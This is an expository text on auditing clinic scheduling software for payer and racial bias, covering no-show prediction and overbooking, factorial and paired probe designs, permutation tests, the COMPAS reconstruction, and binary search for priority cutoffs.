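*The Impact of Probabilistic Classifiers on Appointment Scheduling with No-Shows* (Samorani and Harris, 2019) cites no-show rates of 12% to 30% in primary care and proposes a system for scheduling pooled requests. A statistical model first estimates each patient's chance of missing the visit. An optimizer then fits the requests into fewer slots, choosing the schedule with the lowest weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's overtime.

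To build the first part, they used records of 108,515 appointments at a primary care clinic. Patients missed 11.69% of these appointments. The inputs they list include earlier no-shows, age and the time between booking and visit, but not the payer. A no-show model therefore does not have to use the payer directly, though it may still disadvantage Medicaid patients if they have missed more visits.

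The system overbooks, which means it gives two patients the same slot because one may not come. In one of Samorani and Harris's examples, six patients share four slots, with two patients in the second slot and two in the third. One patient in the second slot doesn't come. Both patients in the third slot do, so one has to wait for the fourth slot, and the patient booked for the fourth has to wait until after the session should have ended.

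Rule (d) is cruder because it moves high-risk patients to a later date, which could defeat its purpose. Samorani and Harris list the time between booking and visit among the factors that correlate with no-shows, and they describe booking at most two days ahead as one way to reduce no-shows. A clinic that wanted to fill its slots would therefore have a reason to see high-risk patients sooner. Rule (d) makes more sense for a clinic that mainly wants to avoid wasting its scarce early slots.

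Prediction is also being used or developed for overbooking. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* describes a platform that predicts no-shows from patients' past demographic data and double-books accordingly. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites simulation research in which overbooking based on individual predictions outperformed overbooking by a uniform percentage.

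### Overbooking and race

Overbooking can make one group wait longer even if everyone gets equally early appointment dates. Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Overbooked and Overlooked* at a large specialty clinic where Black patients had a higher predicted risk of missing visits than other patients. Jercich writes in *Study*, a news report, that the data covered about 40,000 appointments and that the clinic is on the US East Coast.

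The schedulers in the study minimize a weighted sum of all patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime. The schedule with the lowest sum puts the patients with the highest no-show risk into overbooked slots or the slots right after them, where they wait longer if everyone comes. Black patients at the clinic had a higher average no-show risk, so the schedulers put them in these slots disproportionately often, and they waited about 30% longer than other patients.

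Jercich notes that leaving socio-economic information out of the prediction did not remove the disparity. About 10% remained because a patient's record of missed visits still correlated with race.

The most successful remedy changed what the scheduler minimized without changing the predictions. Samorani and colleagues had it minimize the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest, instead of the waiting time of all patients. This "race-aware" objective eliminated the disparity at a similar overall cost. They also tried objectives that did not use race. According to Santa Clara University, one of these cut the disparity from 33.12% to 7.70% and made the clinic 3.56% less efficient.

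People often describe the 30% figure as a measurement from a working system. Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer to see their doc* (2023) attributes it to an algorithm "used by a large specialty clinic". INFORMS's press release *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021) presents it as a finding about doctors' offices and other healthcare facilities in general. In WLRN's *The 'unintended consequences' of using AI in health insurance coverage decisions*, the entrepreneur Jude Odu gives the figure as 33% and says that the system's inputs included the type of insurance. If so, the system's rule would closely resemble rule (d), but his account is second-hand.

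The figure almost certainly comes from a simulation that used the clinic's records. The researchers compared the standard scheduler with several new ones on the same data, and no clinic could have given the same patients all of those schedules. The "state-of-the-art" scheduler was the best existing method, not necessarily one that the clinic had installed. Samorani and Harris wrote in 2019 that most outpatient clinics did not estimate individual no-show risks. The real-world data make the result more realistic, but it is still not an observation of patients whom such a scheduler delayed.

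The 30% also refers to minutes in the waiting room, not days until an appointment. Santa Clara Magazine's *Unhealthy AI* reports that Samorani was separately studying whether Black patients also waited longer to get an appointment. An auditor who recorded only dates would miss the overbooking disparity. If two probes both get 10:00 on day 10, the gap is zero, even if the scheduler will double-book one of those slots.

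Paired tests alone would not be enough, even if the auditor recorded the minutes. Suppose a scheduler predicts no-shows from attendance records and has no information about race. It treats two probes with the same record but different races the same way, yet Black patients as a group may wait longer because more of them have missed visits. A race-aware scheduler may instead treat the two probes differently to equalize the groups' average waits.

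The same could be true of insurance. Shannon Harris, one of the researchers, says in an interview in Virginia Commonwealth University's *Overbooked and Overlooked* that clinics could apply the method to any demographic or socio-economic difference they find. A gap between matched probes is therefore evidence of how the scheduler responds to an attribute. An auditor needs data on a group's actual patients to learn whether they wait longer overall.

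### A neutral scheduler with unequal calendars

Under rule (e), the software uses the payer only to check which calendars a patient may use, then offers every patient the first open slot in those calendars. The 14-day gap arises because the practice put most of each session in the private calendar. The practices in the Berlin audit could have produced their gaps this way.

The difference between rules (b) and (e) could matter to a regulator. Under (b), the regulator would ask the software company why its product reserves slots by payer, whereas under (e) the company could reply that the practice made that choice. But both set-ups give the same function, so (b) and (e) are the same priority rule with different origins.

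### How each rule predicts the gap will change

The auditor can learn more by changing one condition of the original test at a time. Suppose the auditor can make four changes:

- Higher urgency: both probes have urgency 9 instead of 6.
- A good attendance record: both patients have kept many visits elsewhere in the same health system, which halves their predicted no-show risk.
- A quiet week: the same slots are open as before, but only the two probes come in.
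- A different insurance plan: the private probe names a second private insurer, whose members miss 22% of their visits.

The table gives the gap in days that each rule predicts. In the original test, all the gaps are 14 days.

| Rule | Higher urgency | Good attendance record | Quiet week | Different insurance plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Strict payer priority | 14 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| (b) Reserved slots | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
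| (c) Urgency score | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| (d) No-show prediction | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| (e) Separate calendars | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Higher urgency closes the gap under the score because the Medicaid probe now has 9 points and displaces the third private patient, who has 8, from the early block. Under strict priority, the Medicaid probe still comes after every private request, however urgent the probe is.

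A good attendance record affects only the no-show model. It lowers the Medicaid patient's risk from 24% to 12%, below the 20% limit, so both probes get day 10.

In a quiet week, strict priority leaves early slots open after the private probe takes one, so the Medicaid probe also gets one. Reserved slots stay reserved even when no private patient wants them, and the fixed limits in the score and the no-show model still apply, so the Medicaid probe waits until day 24 despite the empty slots. The prediction for (b) and (e) would change if demand stayed low for several weeks, because the two general slots on day 10 might still be open.

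Under the no-show model, the different plan closes the gap by making the private patient wait longer, so both probes get day 24. A good attendance record also closes the gap, but it gives both probes day 10. An auditor who recorded only the gap would write zero in both cases and miss the difference in waiting time.

The other four rules treat all private insurers alike in this example, but a real clinic may not. Patients on different Medicaid plans can also be treated differently. *Implementation of a 3-Tier Priority System for Emergency Department Patients’ Follow-up* reports that patients whose Medicaid plan was in the hospital's network had 3.5 times the odds of getting an orthopaedic follow-up scheduled as those whose plan was outside it (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 6.6). This result doesn't measure waiting times, and the patients may have differed in other ways, but it is a good reason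 for an auditor to record the exact plan.

A changed gap is usually more informative than an unchanged one. If the auditor raised the urgency only to 7, the Medicaid probe would score 7 and still get day 24, so the clinic would appear to ignore urgency even if it used the score. Testing several urgency levels can locate the cutoff. Similarly, an attendance record that lowered the Medicaid patient's no-show risk only to 21% would have no effect under the no-show model.

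Rules (b) and (e) give the same result in every cell of the table. Under both rules, the general slots run out at the same time and the private slots stay closed to the same patients, so no further probe could distinguish them as long as the software and the practice divide the sessions in the same way.

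## Varying the probes to find which attribute matters

A patient's stated insurance can change an appointment date for several reasons. A clinic may expect a Medicaid patient to bring in a lower fee, to miss the visit, or to need prior authorization (the insurer's approval before treatment). A paired test that changes only the insurance measures the combined effect of these expectations. To separate them, the auditor has to vary other attributes.

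### What an insurance label signals

Receptionists may also guess a caller's insurance from other attributes. Scofield's Tulane University press release, *Study shows black and Hispanic patients face longer waits*, describes an audit in which seven women called more than 800 primary care offices in Texas. Each used a pseudonym that she felt signalled her race or ethnicity, asked for the next available appointment and volunteered nothing else. Staff asked Black callers about insurance 44% more often than white callers, and Hispanic callers 25% more often. These percentages are relative, so if staff had asked half of the white callers, they would have asked 72% of the Black callers.

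Janna Wisniewski, who led the audit, thinks that staff associated race with insurance status and that their questions may reflect concern about the caller's ability to pay. This is plausible, and an auditor could test it by also varying what callers say about insurance at the start. If staff were using race to guess whether callers could pay, any difference in treatment should shrink when every caller begins by naming the same private plan.

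Black and Hispanic callers were more likely than white callers to get an appointment, but their appointments were later. The first result could partly explain the second. Suppose the first opening is on day 5 at five offices and on day 25 at five others. If all ten offer Black callers their first opening, but the five with later openings turn white callers away, Black callers wait 15 days on average and white callers wait 5, even though no office gave a Black caller a later date than a white caller.

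Wisniewski suggests automated scheduling as one possible remedy. It would remove the receptionist's guess, but a no-show model can produce a similar prediction from past data.

### Crossing the attributes

In a factorial design, the auditor sends probes with every combination of the chosen attributes' values. Four attributes with two values each, such as payer, attendance record, postcode and urgency, give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The insurance plan can't be varied independently of the payer, because a Medicaid plan can't be combined with a private payer. The auditor can choose two plans from each payer, which doubles the number of combinations to 32, and compare plans only within the same payer.

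The main effect of an attribute is how much the wait changes when that attribute changes, averaged over all combinations of the other attributes. An interaction is how much the effect of one attribute changes when another attribute changes. If Medicaid adds 14 days to the wait for a routine visit and 4 days to the wait for an urgent one, the interaction between payer and urgency is 10 days.

With one probe per combination, the auditor can estimate every main effect by comparing 16 probes with 16 others, because each probe contributes to all four comparisons. Changing one attribute at a time from a common starting point would require 16 probes at the starting point and 16 for each change, or 80 in total, and would reveal nothing about interactions.

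The auditor can send the 32 requests in 16 pairs, with the two requests in each pair differing only in the payer and its plan, so that both are scheduled against nearly the same calendar. Urgency, postcode and attendance vary between pairs sent on different days, so changes in the calendar make their effects harder to measure. The auditor should therefore assign combinations of these three attributes to days at random.

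### Payer and attendance record

Varying only two attributes is enough to distinguish strict payer priority (a) from the no-show prediction (d) at the hypothetical clinic. As before, a good attendance record halves the no-show risk, which brings the Medicaid probe's risk below the 20% limit.

| Rule and attendance record | Private probe | Medicaid probe | Gap (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Strict priority, original record | day 10 | day 24 | 14 |
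| (a) Strict priority, good record | day 10 | day 24 | 14 |
| (d) No-show prediction, original record | day 10 | day 24 | 14 |
| (d) No-show prediction, good record | day 10 | day 10 | 0 |

Under strict priority, the main effect of the payer is 14 days and the interaction is zero. Under the no-show model, the main effect is (14 + 0) / 2 = 7 days and the interaction is 14 − 0 = 14 days. Patients at the second clinic face a gap of either 14 days or zero, so the main effect is misleading on its own.

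An interaction of 14 days rules out strict priority, but it doesn't prove that the clinic predicts no-shows. A simpler rule would give the same four dates: private patients always get the early block, and Medicaid patients get it only with a good attendance record. The auditor can distinguish the two rules by giving both probes a worse record that doubles their no-show risk. If the clinic predicts no-shows, the private probe's risk rises from 12% to 24%, so both probes get day 24 and the gap is zero. Under the simpler rule, the private probe still gets day 10, so the gap is 14 days.

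The dates can also show an interaction between Medicaid and a poor attendance record even when the software doesn't treat that combination specially. In this no-show model, Medicaid doubles the risk whatever the attendance record. The interaction arises only because the scheduler turns a continuous risk into one of two dates.

### Why interactions need more probes

Suppose the auditor divides *N* probes equally among the four combinations of payer and attendance record, and waits within each combination have a standard deviation of σ. The average wait in one combination has a variance of σ² / (*N*/4) = 4σ²/*N*. Let *G*₁ be the gap with the original record and *G*₂ the gap with a good record. Each gap is a difference between two averages, so its variance is 8σ²/*N*. Then

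main effect = (*G*₁ + *G*₂) / 2, with variance (8σ²/*N* + 8σ²/*N*) / 4 = 4σ²/*N*,

interaction = *G*₁ − *G*₂, with variance 8σ²/*N* + 8σ²/*N* = 16σ²/*N*.

The interaction estimate has four times the variance of a main effect estimate, so the auditor needs four times as many probes to measure it equally precisely. If σ is 10 days, detecting a main effect of 5 days with 80% power takes about 125 probes. Detecting an interaction of 5 days takes about 500, and detecting one of 2.5 days takes about 2,000. The factor of four also applies if the auditor uses paired gaps, because the interaction compares one half of the pairs with the other half instead of averaging them all.

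Some textbooks define the interaction as half of *G*₁ − *G*₂, which gives its estimate the same variance as the main effect's. This doesn't make the interaction easier to detect, because the quantity to be detected is also half as large.

The no-show model is a favourable case because its interaction is twice as large as its main effect (14 days against 7), so the auditor needs the same number of probes to detect either. Subtler rules would be much harder to detect. Four attributes also have six possible two-way interactions. If none existed and the auditor tested each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26%, assuming independent tests. It is therefore better to choose in advance which interactions to test, based on the rules the auditor wants to distinguish.

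### Direct and indirect influence

A scheduler can make Medicaid patients wait longer without using the payer. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk et al., 2016) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used the applicant's postcode. Race has no direct influence on such a decision, because changing it alone changes nothing, but it has an indirect influence in a segregated city, where postcode is closely linked to race.

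The method of Adler and colleagues measures both kinds of influence together. It changes the other attributes in a dataset just enough that they no longer predict the attribute of interest. The auditor then runs the model on the altered data and records how much its outputs change.

Suppose a scheduler ignores the payer but starts patients with four or more missed visits at day 24 and everyone else at day 10. Three Medicaid patients have missed 2, 4 and 6 visits, and three private patients have missed 0, 2 and 4. To hide the payer, the auditor sorts each group by missed visits, pairs the patients who have the same rank, and replaces both patients' counts with their average.

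| Group | Missed visits | Dates offered | Altered missed visits | New dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | 2, 4, 6 | 10, 24, 24 | 1, 3, 5 | 10, 10, 24 |
| Private | 0, 2, 4 | 10, 10, 24 | 1, 3, 5 | 10, 10, 24 |

Before the change, Medicaid patients wait 4.7 days longer on average. After it, the groups wait equally long, and one of the six dates has changed. Deleting the payer field from this scheduler would not help Medicaid patients, because the scheduler never used it.

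Adler and colleagues tested their method on 6,000 artificial records in two equal classes. Attribute A was the row number, B was twice A, and C was minus A. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts records by a series of yes-or-no questions, and it classified the records perfectly with a single question about A. Under an earlier method that measured direct influence, scrambling A cut accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing, while scrambling B or C had no effect. Under the new method, removing any of the three cut accuracy to between 50% and 53%, because removing B or C also means altering A.

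Both results are correct. An auditor needs the first to learn which fields the tree uses and the second to learn whether people with different values of B get different results.

Adler and colleagues' method alters one attribute at a time, so they can't guarantee that it removes all of the payer's influence. Several altered attributes together might still reveal the payer. The method also requires a realistic set of records and the ability to run the model on altered copies, and outside auditors of a scheduler rarely have either.

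Auditors can sometimes combine probes with population data to estimate the gap in waits between groups. Suppose a factorial audit finds that one postcode adds 10 days to the wait and the payer adds nothing. If 60% of the clinic's Medicaid patients and 20% of its private patients live in that postcode, the Medicaid group waits 10 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 4 days longer on average.

### Randomized probes and permutation tests

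Even a clear gap between two probes cannot prove that the payer matters. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) proved that any black-box analysis of whether a website uses a piece of information carries some risk of error. Their main case was Google's choice of ads.

Suppose a scheduler that uses the payer gives the private probe day 10 and the Medicaid probe day 24. Another scheduler could ignore the payer and assign dates from a fixed list, with day 10 for the first request and day 24 for the second. An auditor who judged only by the dates would reach the same conclusion about both schedulers and would be wrong about one. A second theorem shows that equal dates in every test cannot prove that the payer never matters, because a scheduler could give those same dates and still use the payer for a request the auditor did not send.

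Random assignment makes the first kind of error unlikely. The auditor plans eight requests and randomly chooses four to name Medicaid. A fixed list of dates would then match the payers only by chance, and a permutation test calculates how likely such a match is. The auditor calculates the difference in average wait for every way of assigning four of the eight requests to Medicaid, leaving the dates unchanged. The *p*-value is the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

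There are 70 ways to choose which four of eight requests name Medicaid. If all four Medicaid probes get day 24 and all four private probes get day 10, only the actual assignment gives such a large difference, so *p* = 1/70, or 1.4%. If one of the Medicaid probes gets day 10 instead, five assignments, including the actual one, give a difference as large as the one observed, and *p* rises to 7.1%. In a paired test, the auditor tosses a coin to decide which probe of each pair names Medicaid. If the Medicaid probe gets the later date in all of five pairs, *p* = 1/2⁵, or 3.1%.

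This test doesn't assume that waits follow a particular distribution, which is useful because a few waits are often extremely long. It also remains valid when the probes affect each other. Tschantz and colleagues found such effects in Google's ads. In one run, a browser received 37 different ads when it ran alone and 25 when seven other browsers ran beside it, and three more runs showed the same pattern. Probes that compete for slots also affect each other. A small *p*-value would still be good evidence that the payer matters somewhere, but the measured gap might differ from the one a single patient would face.

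The test also cannot show which part of a larger system causes a difference. Tschantz and colleagues point out that Google might pass information to an advertiser, whose response then changes the ads. The experiment would detect the combined effect of Google and its advertisers, even if Google's own software did not use the information to choose ads. Similarly, a booking site might send the patient's member number to the insurer and show slots only after a reply. If one insurer took a day to answer, its patients would get later dates even if the scheduler treated all insurers alike.

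A site may also recognize probes and respond to them unusually. Tschantz and colleagues note that this would not refute the finding that the site uses the information, but ordinary users might never see the effect.

### Reconstructing COMPAS from its scores

Reconstructing a hidden rule is much harder when an auditor cannot choose the inputs, as the attempt to reconstruct COMPAS shows. COMPAS is a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime, and US courts have used it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, could not submit invented defendants, so they worked from the scores and public records of real people in Broward County, Florida.

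The vendor's guide for practitioners gave a formula for the violence score in which age had a constant weight. Rudin and colleagues tested this by looking at people with the lowest score for their age. Someone with no criminal history before the current arrest should have few other points, so the score should mostly reflect age. If age had a constant weight, the lowest scores at each age would lie on a straight line, but they lay on a curve.

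Rudin and colleagues fitted a curve to 100 people and estimated that each additional year of age lowered the COMPAS general score by 0.056 points up to about age 33, by 0.032 points from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 points after that. The estimate depends on several assumptions, including that the score is a sum of separate terms and that, at most ages, the data include someone with the minimum value on every other term. The method also works better because COMPAS scores don't depend on a calendar. A scheduler's dates would change with the open slots, which would make the curve harder to estimate.

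With many inputs missing, the researchers could reconstruct little beyond the effect of age. They had all 4 items on criminal involvement and 8 of the 9 on past violence, but none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. They could not explain most of what remained after subtracting the effect of age, and could not tell whether this was because of the missing items, errors in the data or a wrong model.

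They also raised a good objection to a well-known analysis by the news organization ProPublica, which had found that Black defendants got higher scores even after accounting for age and criminal history. ProPublica had assumed a constant effect of age. Black defendants in the data were younger on average, so an error in modeling age could look like an effect of race. A factorial audit avoids this problem because the auditor tests every combination of payer, postcode and attendance record, so these attributes are uncorrelated by design.

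The evidence for their own conclusion, that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known, is less convincing. With one of their methods, adding race reduced the typical error in predicting the rest of the general score only from 0.520 to 0.506. But if the defendants fell into two equal racial groups, a reduction of that size could correspond to a difference of about 0.24 points between the groups, which is as much as four years of age changes a young defendant's score. A small gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an attribute has little effect.

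The vendor, Northpointe (now equivant), replied in a published commentary. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote it as saying that the guide gave a "clearly informal description" and that discussing how the score transforms its variables was beyond the guide's scope. They take this as a sign that their curve for age may be right, though Northpointe did not publish the actual function. Defendants lack the full access to COMPAS's variables and logic that Northpointe said agencies using it have.

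Northpointe also pointed out in its reply mistakes that outsiders can easily make. Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, but Northpointe said that the score uses arrests. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, the relationship between the score and criminal history became somewhat clearer. They had also described COMPAS as based on 137 variables. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different article, equivant had said that most of the 137 describe a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accepted that the violence score uses at most 26.

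### Attributes a tester cannot set

An auditor who calls as a patient can usually choose which postcode or plan to give. An attendance record is much harder to set, because it sits in the health system's files and an invented patient has none. The test that distinguishes strict priority from the no-show model may therefore be impossible without help from the clinic, which could create test records.

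Real patients could volunteer to make the requests, using their own records of kept or missed visits. But the auditor cannot assign those records at random, and patients who miss visits may also differ in age, diagnosis or address. The comparison would then have the same weakness as the COMPAS analysis. The auditor could reduce the problem by choosing volunteers who are otherwise similar, but only for attributes the auditor knows about.

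Some systems require a valid member number before they show any dates, so auditors cannot test them with invented patients. Booking rules can also limit how far auditors can vary urgency. According to TechTarget, patients booking urgent care at Community Health Network must tick a box to confirm that their symptoms are not an emergency. An auditor can compare milder complaints there, but a probe that reported an emergency would get no slot.

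Software that books on a patient's behalf could make large factorial audits cheaper. Hughes (2026) reports in *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* that the booking company Zocdoc opened its platform to AI agents in October 2026. Agent traffic had grown almost 30-fold since July. Zocdoc's chief executive called the decision a "contrarian move" because much of the industry remained wary of such agents. In *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026), Nabile Safdar of Emory Healthcare says that health systems must choose between blocking patients' agents and building their own.

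Zocdoc requires agents to register and to obtain the patient's consent before they book or cancel. An invented patient cannot give consent, so an auditor who followed these rules could at most use an agent to search for dates. Registration would also reveal that a request came from an agent, and a scheduler could treat those requests differently. The auditor can check for this by making the same search through an agent and by hand, in random order, and treating the difference as another main effect.

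## Finding cutoffs and trade-offs

Rule (c) adds 3 points to the urgency score for private insurance and sets a cutoff of 8. At the hypothetical clinic, privately insured patients therefore need an urgency of at least 5 to get a day-10 appointment, while Medicaid patients need at least 8.

| Urgency of both probes | Private probe | Medicaid probe | Gap (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | day 24 | day 24 | 0 |
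| 5 to 7 | day 10 | day 24 | 14 |
| 8 to 10 | day 10 | day 10 | 0 |

A pair at urgency 6 shows the full gap, but a pair at 3 or 9 shows none. Even a factorial audit would miss the payer's influence if it tested urgency only at 3 and 9, because the payer's main effect and its interaction with urgency would both be zero.

### How the matched level affects the result

In 1993, the economists Heckman and Siegelman raised a broader objection to hiring audits. They showed that a gap can appear in favor of either group even if employers hold both groups to the same standard and the groups are equally good on average. Which group it favors depends on how high the auditors set the matched qualifications. The gap arises because employers have to guess at whatever an application leaves out, and the guesses may vary more for one group.

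Clinics could produce the same effect. Suppose that many clinics give an early slot to every patient whom a nurse rates at 8 or more, whatever the payer. The nurse starts from the urgency stated in the referral and adjusts it for what the referral doesn't mention. The adjustments follow a normal distribution and average zero for both payers, but their standard deviation is 1 point for private patients and 1.5 points for Medicaid patients, perhaps because Medicaid referrals contain less detail. These are the shares of probes that get an early slot:

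| Stated urgency | Private probes | Medicaid probes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16% | 25% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 84% | 75% |

An audit at urgency 7 would suggest that the clinics favour Medicaid patients, and an audit at urgency 9 would suggest the opposite. A probe at 7 succeeds only with a large upward adjustment, and a probe at 9 fails only with a large downward one. Both are more common when adjustments vary more. The two spreads match those in a hiring example in Heckman's *Detecting Discrimination* (1998).

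Heckman also argued that the hiring audits contained little evidence of discrimination, because employers in Chicago and Denver treated both testers alike in about 86% of cases. But in 147 of the 197 Chicago audits, neither tester got the job. Like two probes at urgency 3, these pairs can get the same answer whether or not the employer applies the same cutoff to both groups. In the other 50 audits, both testers got the job in 22, only the white tester in 19 and only the Black tester in 9.

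The objection is strongest when people interpret the requests. If a program uses only the fields in the request and the state of the calendar, no guesswork is involved, so any gap it produces comes from its priority rule. Even then, auditors can infer little about the gap at one urgency level from the gap at another.

### Neumark's correction

Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, showed how auditors can separate a stricter cutoff from a wider spread if they vary a qualification that affects the outcome. In the clinic example, that qualification is urgency. Let *u* be the stated urgency and Φ the normal distribution function, which converts a distance from the cutoff, in standard deviations, into a probability. Then

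P(early slot, private) = Φ(β*u* − *c*),

P(early slot, Medicaid) = Φ((β*u* + γ − *c*) / σ).

Here β is the effect of one point of urgency, *c* is the cutoff, and σ is the spread for Medicaid patients relative to the spread for private patients. If clinics hold Medicaid patients to a stricter standard, γ is negative. The auditor cannot separate γ from σ with probes at only one urgency level. Probes at two levels give four shares, which are enough to solve for the four unknowns.

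In the table above, private probes are 1 standard deviation below the cutoff at urgency 7 and 1 above it at urgency 9. Medicaid probes are 0.67 standard deviations below and above it at the same urgencies. The two-point increase in urgency therefore moves private probes by 2 standard deviations and Medicaid probes by 1.33, so σ is 2 / 1.33 = 1.5. Multiplying the Medicaid distances by 1.5 gives −1 and 1, which match the private distances, so γ is zero.

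Now suppose the clinics required a rating of 9 from Medicaid patients. Their shares would be 9% at urgency 7 and 50% at urgency 9, which correspond to distances of −1.33 and 0. Multiplying these by 1.5 gives −2 and 0. Both are 1 lower than the private distances, so the calculation recovers the extra point the clinics require.

The method assumes that the clinics use a cutoff, that the unobserved part follows a normal distribution, and that a point of urgency counts equally for both payers. The last assumption is the most vulnerable, because if nurses discounted the urgency stated on Medicaid referrals, the weaker effect of urgency would look like a wider spread in the unobserved part. An auditor who varies several attributes can partly test for this, since a wider spread should shrink all their effects by the same factor. Unequal factors would refute the assumption, though it could still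 be false if the factors were equal.

Neumark applied the correction to an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and about 3 percentage points fewer with Black-sounding names. He estimated that the lower value employers placed on Black applicants reduced callbacks by 5.4 to 8.6 percentage points, and that a wider spread offset part of this reduction. But the estimated spreads did not differ significantly between the two groups in any of his four main versions, and the estimated effect of the lower valuation was significant at the 5% level in only one. The estimates became more precise when he dropped the attributes that fitted his assumption worst, but he chose those attributes using the same data, which makes the improvement less convincing.

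### Halving the range

An auditor can avoid choosing a single level by searching for each payer's cutoff. Suppose the auditor knows only that Medicaid patients at the clinic get day 10 from some whole-number urgency upwards, or never. The auditor starts near the middle of the range:

1. A probe at urgency 5 gets day 24, so the cutoff is above 5.
2. A probe at 8 gets day 10, so the cutoff is 6, 7 or 8.
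3. A probe at 7 gets day 24, so the cutoff is 8.

Each probe rules out about half of the remaining possible cutoffs, so the search finds the correct one among *n* possibilities in at most log₂ *n* probes, rounded up. With 64 possible cutoffs, it takes 6 probes, while trying each level in turn could take 63.

Choosing the probes reduces the number needed. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares this search with learning from random examples. Locating a cutoff to within a fraction ε of the range takes a number of chosen queries proportional to log(1/ε), but a number of random examples proportional to 1/ε. To get within 1%, an auditor needs 7 chosen probes. Someone who only watched ordinary patients' bookings would need on the order of 100, since few patients would happen to be near the cutoff.

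Halving fails if the scheduler gives special treatment only to a narrow band. Suppose a clinic offers early slots at just one of 64 urgency levels. A probe at any other level gets a late date, which doesn't reveal whether the special level is higher or lower. Wang and Dughmi show that the number of queries needed then grows in proportion to the number of levels, however the learner chooses the queries.

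An auditor can create this problem unnecessarily by recording only gaps. If the two payers' cutoffs are one level apart on a 64-level scale, the gap appears at a single level, and finding it could take 64 pairs. Two separate searches would find both cutoffs with 12 probes. Pairs work just as well if the auditor records both dates, because two late dates show that the level is below both cutoffs, and two early dates show that it is at or above both.

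Checking a cutoff that somebody has disclosed is even easier than finding one. If a former employee claims that the Medicaid cutoff is 8, probes at 7 and 8 are enough to test the claim, however long the scale is. For some rules, the difference between checking and discovering is much larger. Wang and Dughmi construct a class of rules in which two well-chosen queries confirm the correct rule's answers on any finite list of requests, but no method can discover the rule at the logarithmic rate of a cutoff search.

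### When some answers are wrong

A cancellation may give a Medicaid patient an early slot that the usual cutoff would have ruled out. After one such result, a standard binary search discards the half of the range that contains the true cutoff and never returns to it.

Noisy binary search keeps every candidate cutoff and adjusts its weight after each answer. If 10% of answers are wrong, the auditor starts with equal weights on all 64 cutoffs and sends a probe at the level that divides the total weight most evenly. The auditor then multiplies the weight of each cutoff that fits the answer by 0.9 and the weight of every other cutoff by 0.1, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. After the first probe, the half that fits the answer has 90% of the weight. If that answer was wrong, later answers will move the weight back. The search stops when one cutoff has enough of the weight, such as 95%.

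Information theory gives a rough count of the probes. Identifying one of 64 cutoffs requires log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information. If a share *p* of answers is wrong, each answer provides at most 1 − *H*(*p*) bits, where

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

*H*(0.1) is 0.469, so the leading term is 6 / 0.531, or about 11 probes.

The auditor needs more probes to reach a stated level of confidence. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2025), in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, give a method that finds the cutoff with probability at least 1 − δ. If all *n* cutoffs are equally likely beforehand, its expected number of queries is at most

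(log₂ *n* + log₂(1/δ) + 3) / (1 − *H*(*p*)).

For 64 cutoffs, 10% errors and 95% confidence, this comes to about 25. Burnashev and Zigangirov published a similar bound in 1974, with log₂((1 − *p*)/*p*) in place of the 3, which also gives about 25.

These bounds are guarantees, and a simpler method can use fewer probes on a short scale. The auditor can follow the ordinary halving search but repeat each probe until three answers agree. With 10% errors, this takes 3.3 probes per step on average, or about 20 for all six steps, and finds the correct cutoff about 95% of the time. Repetition is less efficient on longer scales because each additional step is another chance of a mistake, so every step has to be more reliable. Repetition increases the number of probes by a logarithmic factor, according to *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009). Any method needs more probes to reach higher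 confidence, according to a lower bound in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023).

All these calculations assume that errors are independent. If a cancelled slot stays open all afternoon, three probes sent that afternoon will repeat the same error, so the auditor should spread repetitions over different days. At a clinic that pools requests overnight, 20 probes sent one at a time take 20 nights, and the operator may change the cutoff in the meantime.

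### Cutoffs that depend on competing requests

Under rule (c), a score of 8 doesn't guarantee an early slot, because the early block has room for only four requests. A single probe that arrives first, and so wins any tie, must score at least 8 and match or exceed the fourth-highest score among the competing requests.

| Night | Competing scores | Score needed | Medicaid cutoff | Private cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
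| Original | 12, 10, 8, 6 | 8 | urgency 8 | urgency 5 |
| Stronger competition | 12, 11, 10, 10 | 10 | urgency 10 | urgency 7 |

The priority rule is the same on both nights, but the effective cutoffs differ by 2 points. An auditor who sent a Medicaid probe at urgency 9 on the second night would get a slot on day 24 and wrongly conclude that the cutoff was always above 9.

The cutoff varies from night to night, so more repetitions would not reveal a single correct one. If half of all nights resembled each row, Medicaid patients would never get day 10 at urgency 7, would get it half the time at 8 or 9, and would always get it at 10. *Noisy binary search and its applications* (Karp and Kleinberg, 2007) analyses this kind of problem using a sequence of coins, ordered by increasing chance of landing heads. The task is to find where that chance crosses a chosen value. In the audit, each urgency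 level is a coin and an early slot counts as heads.

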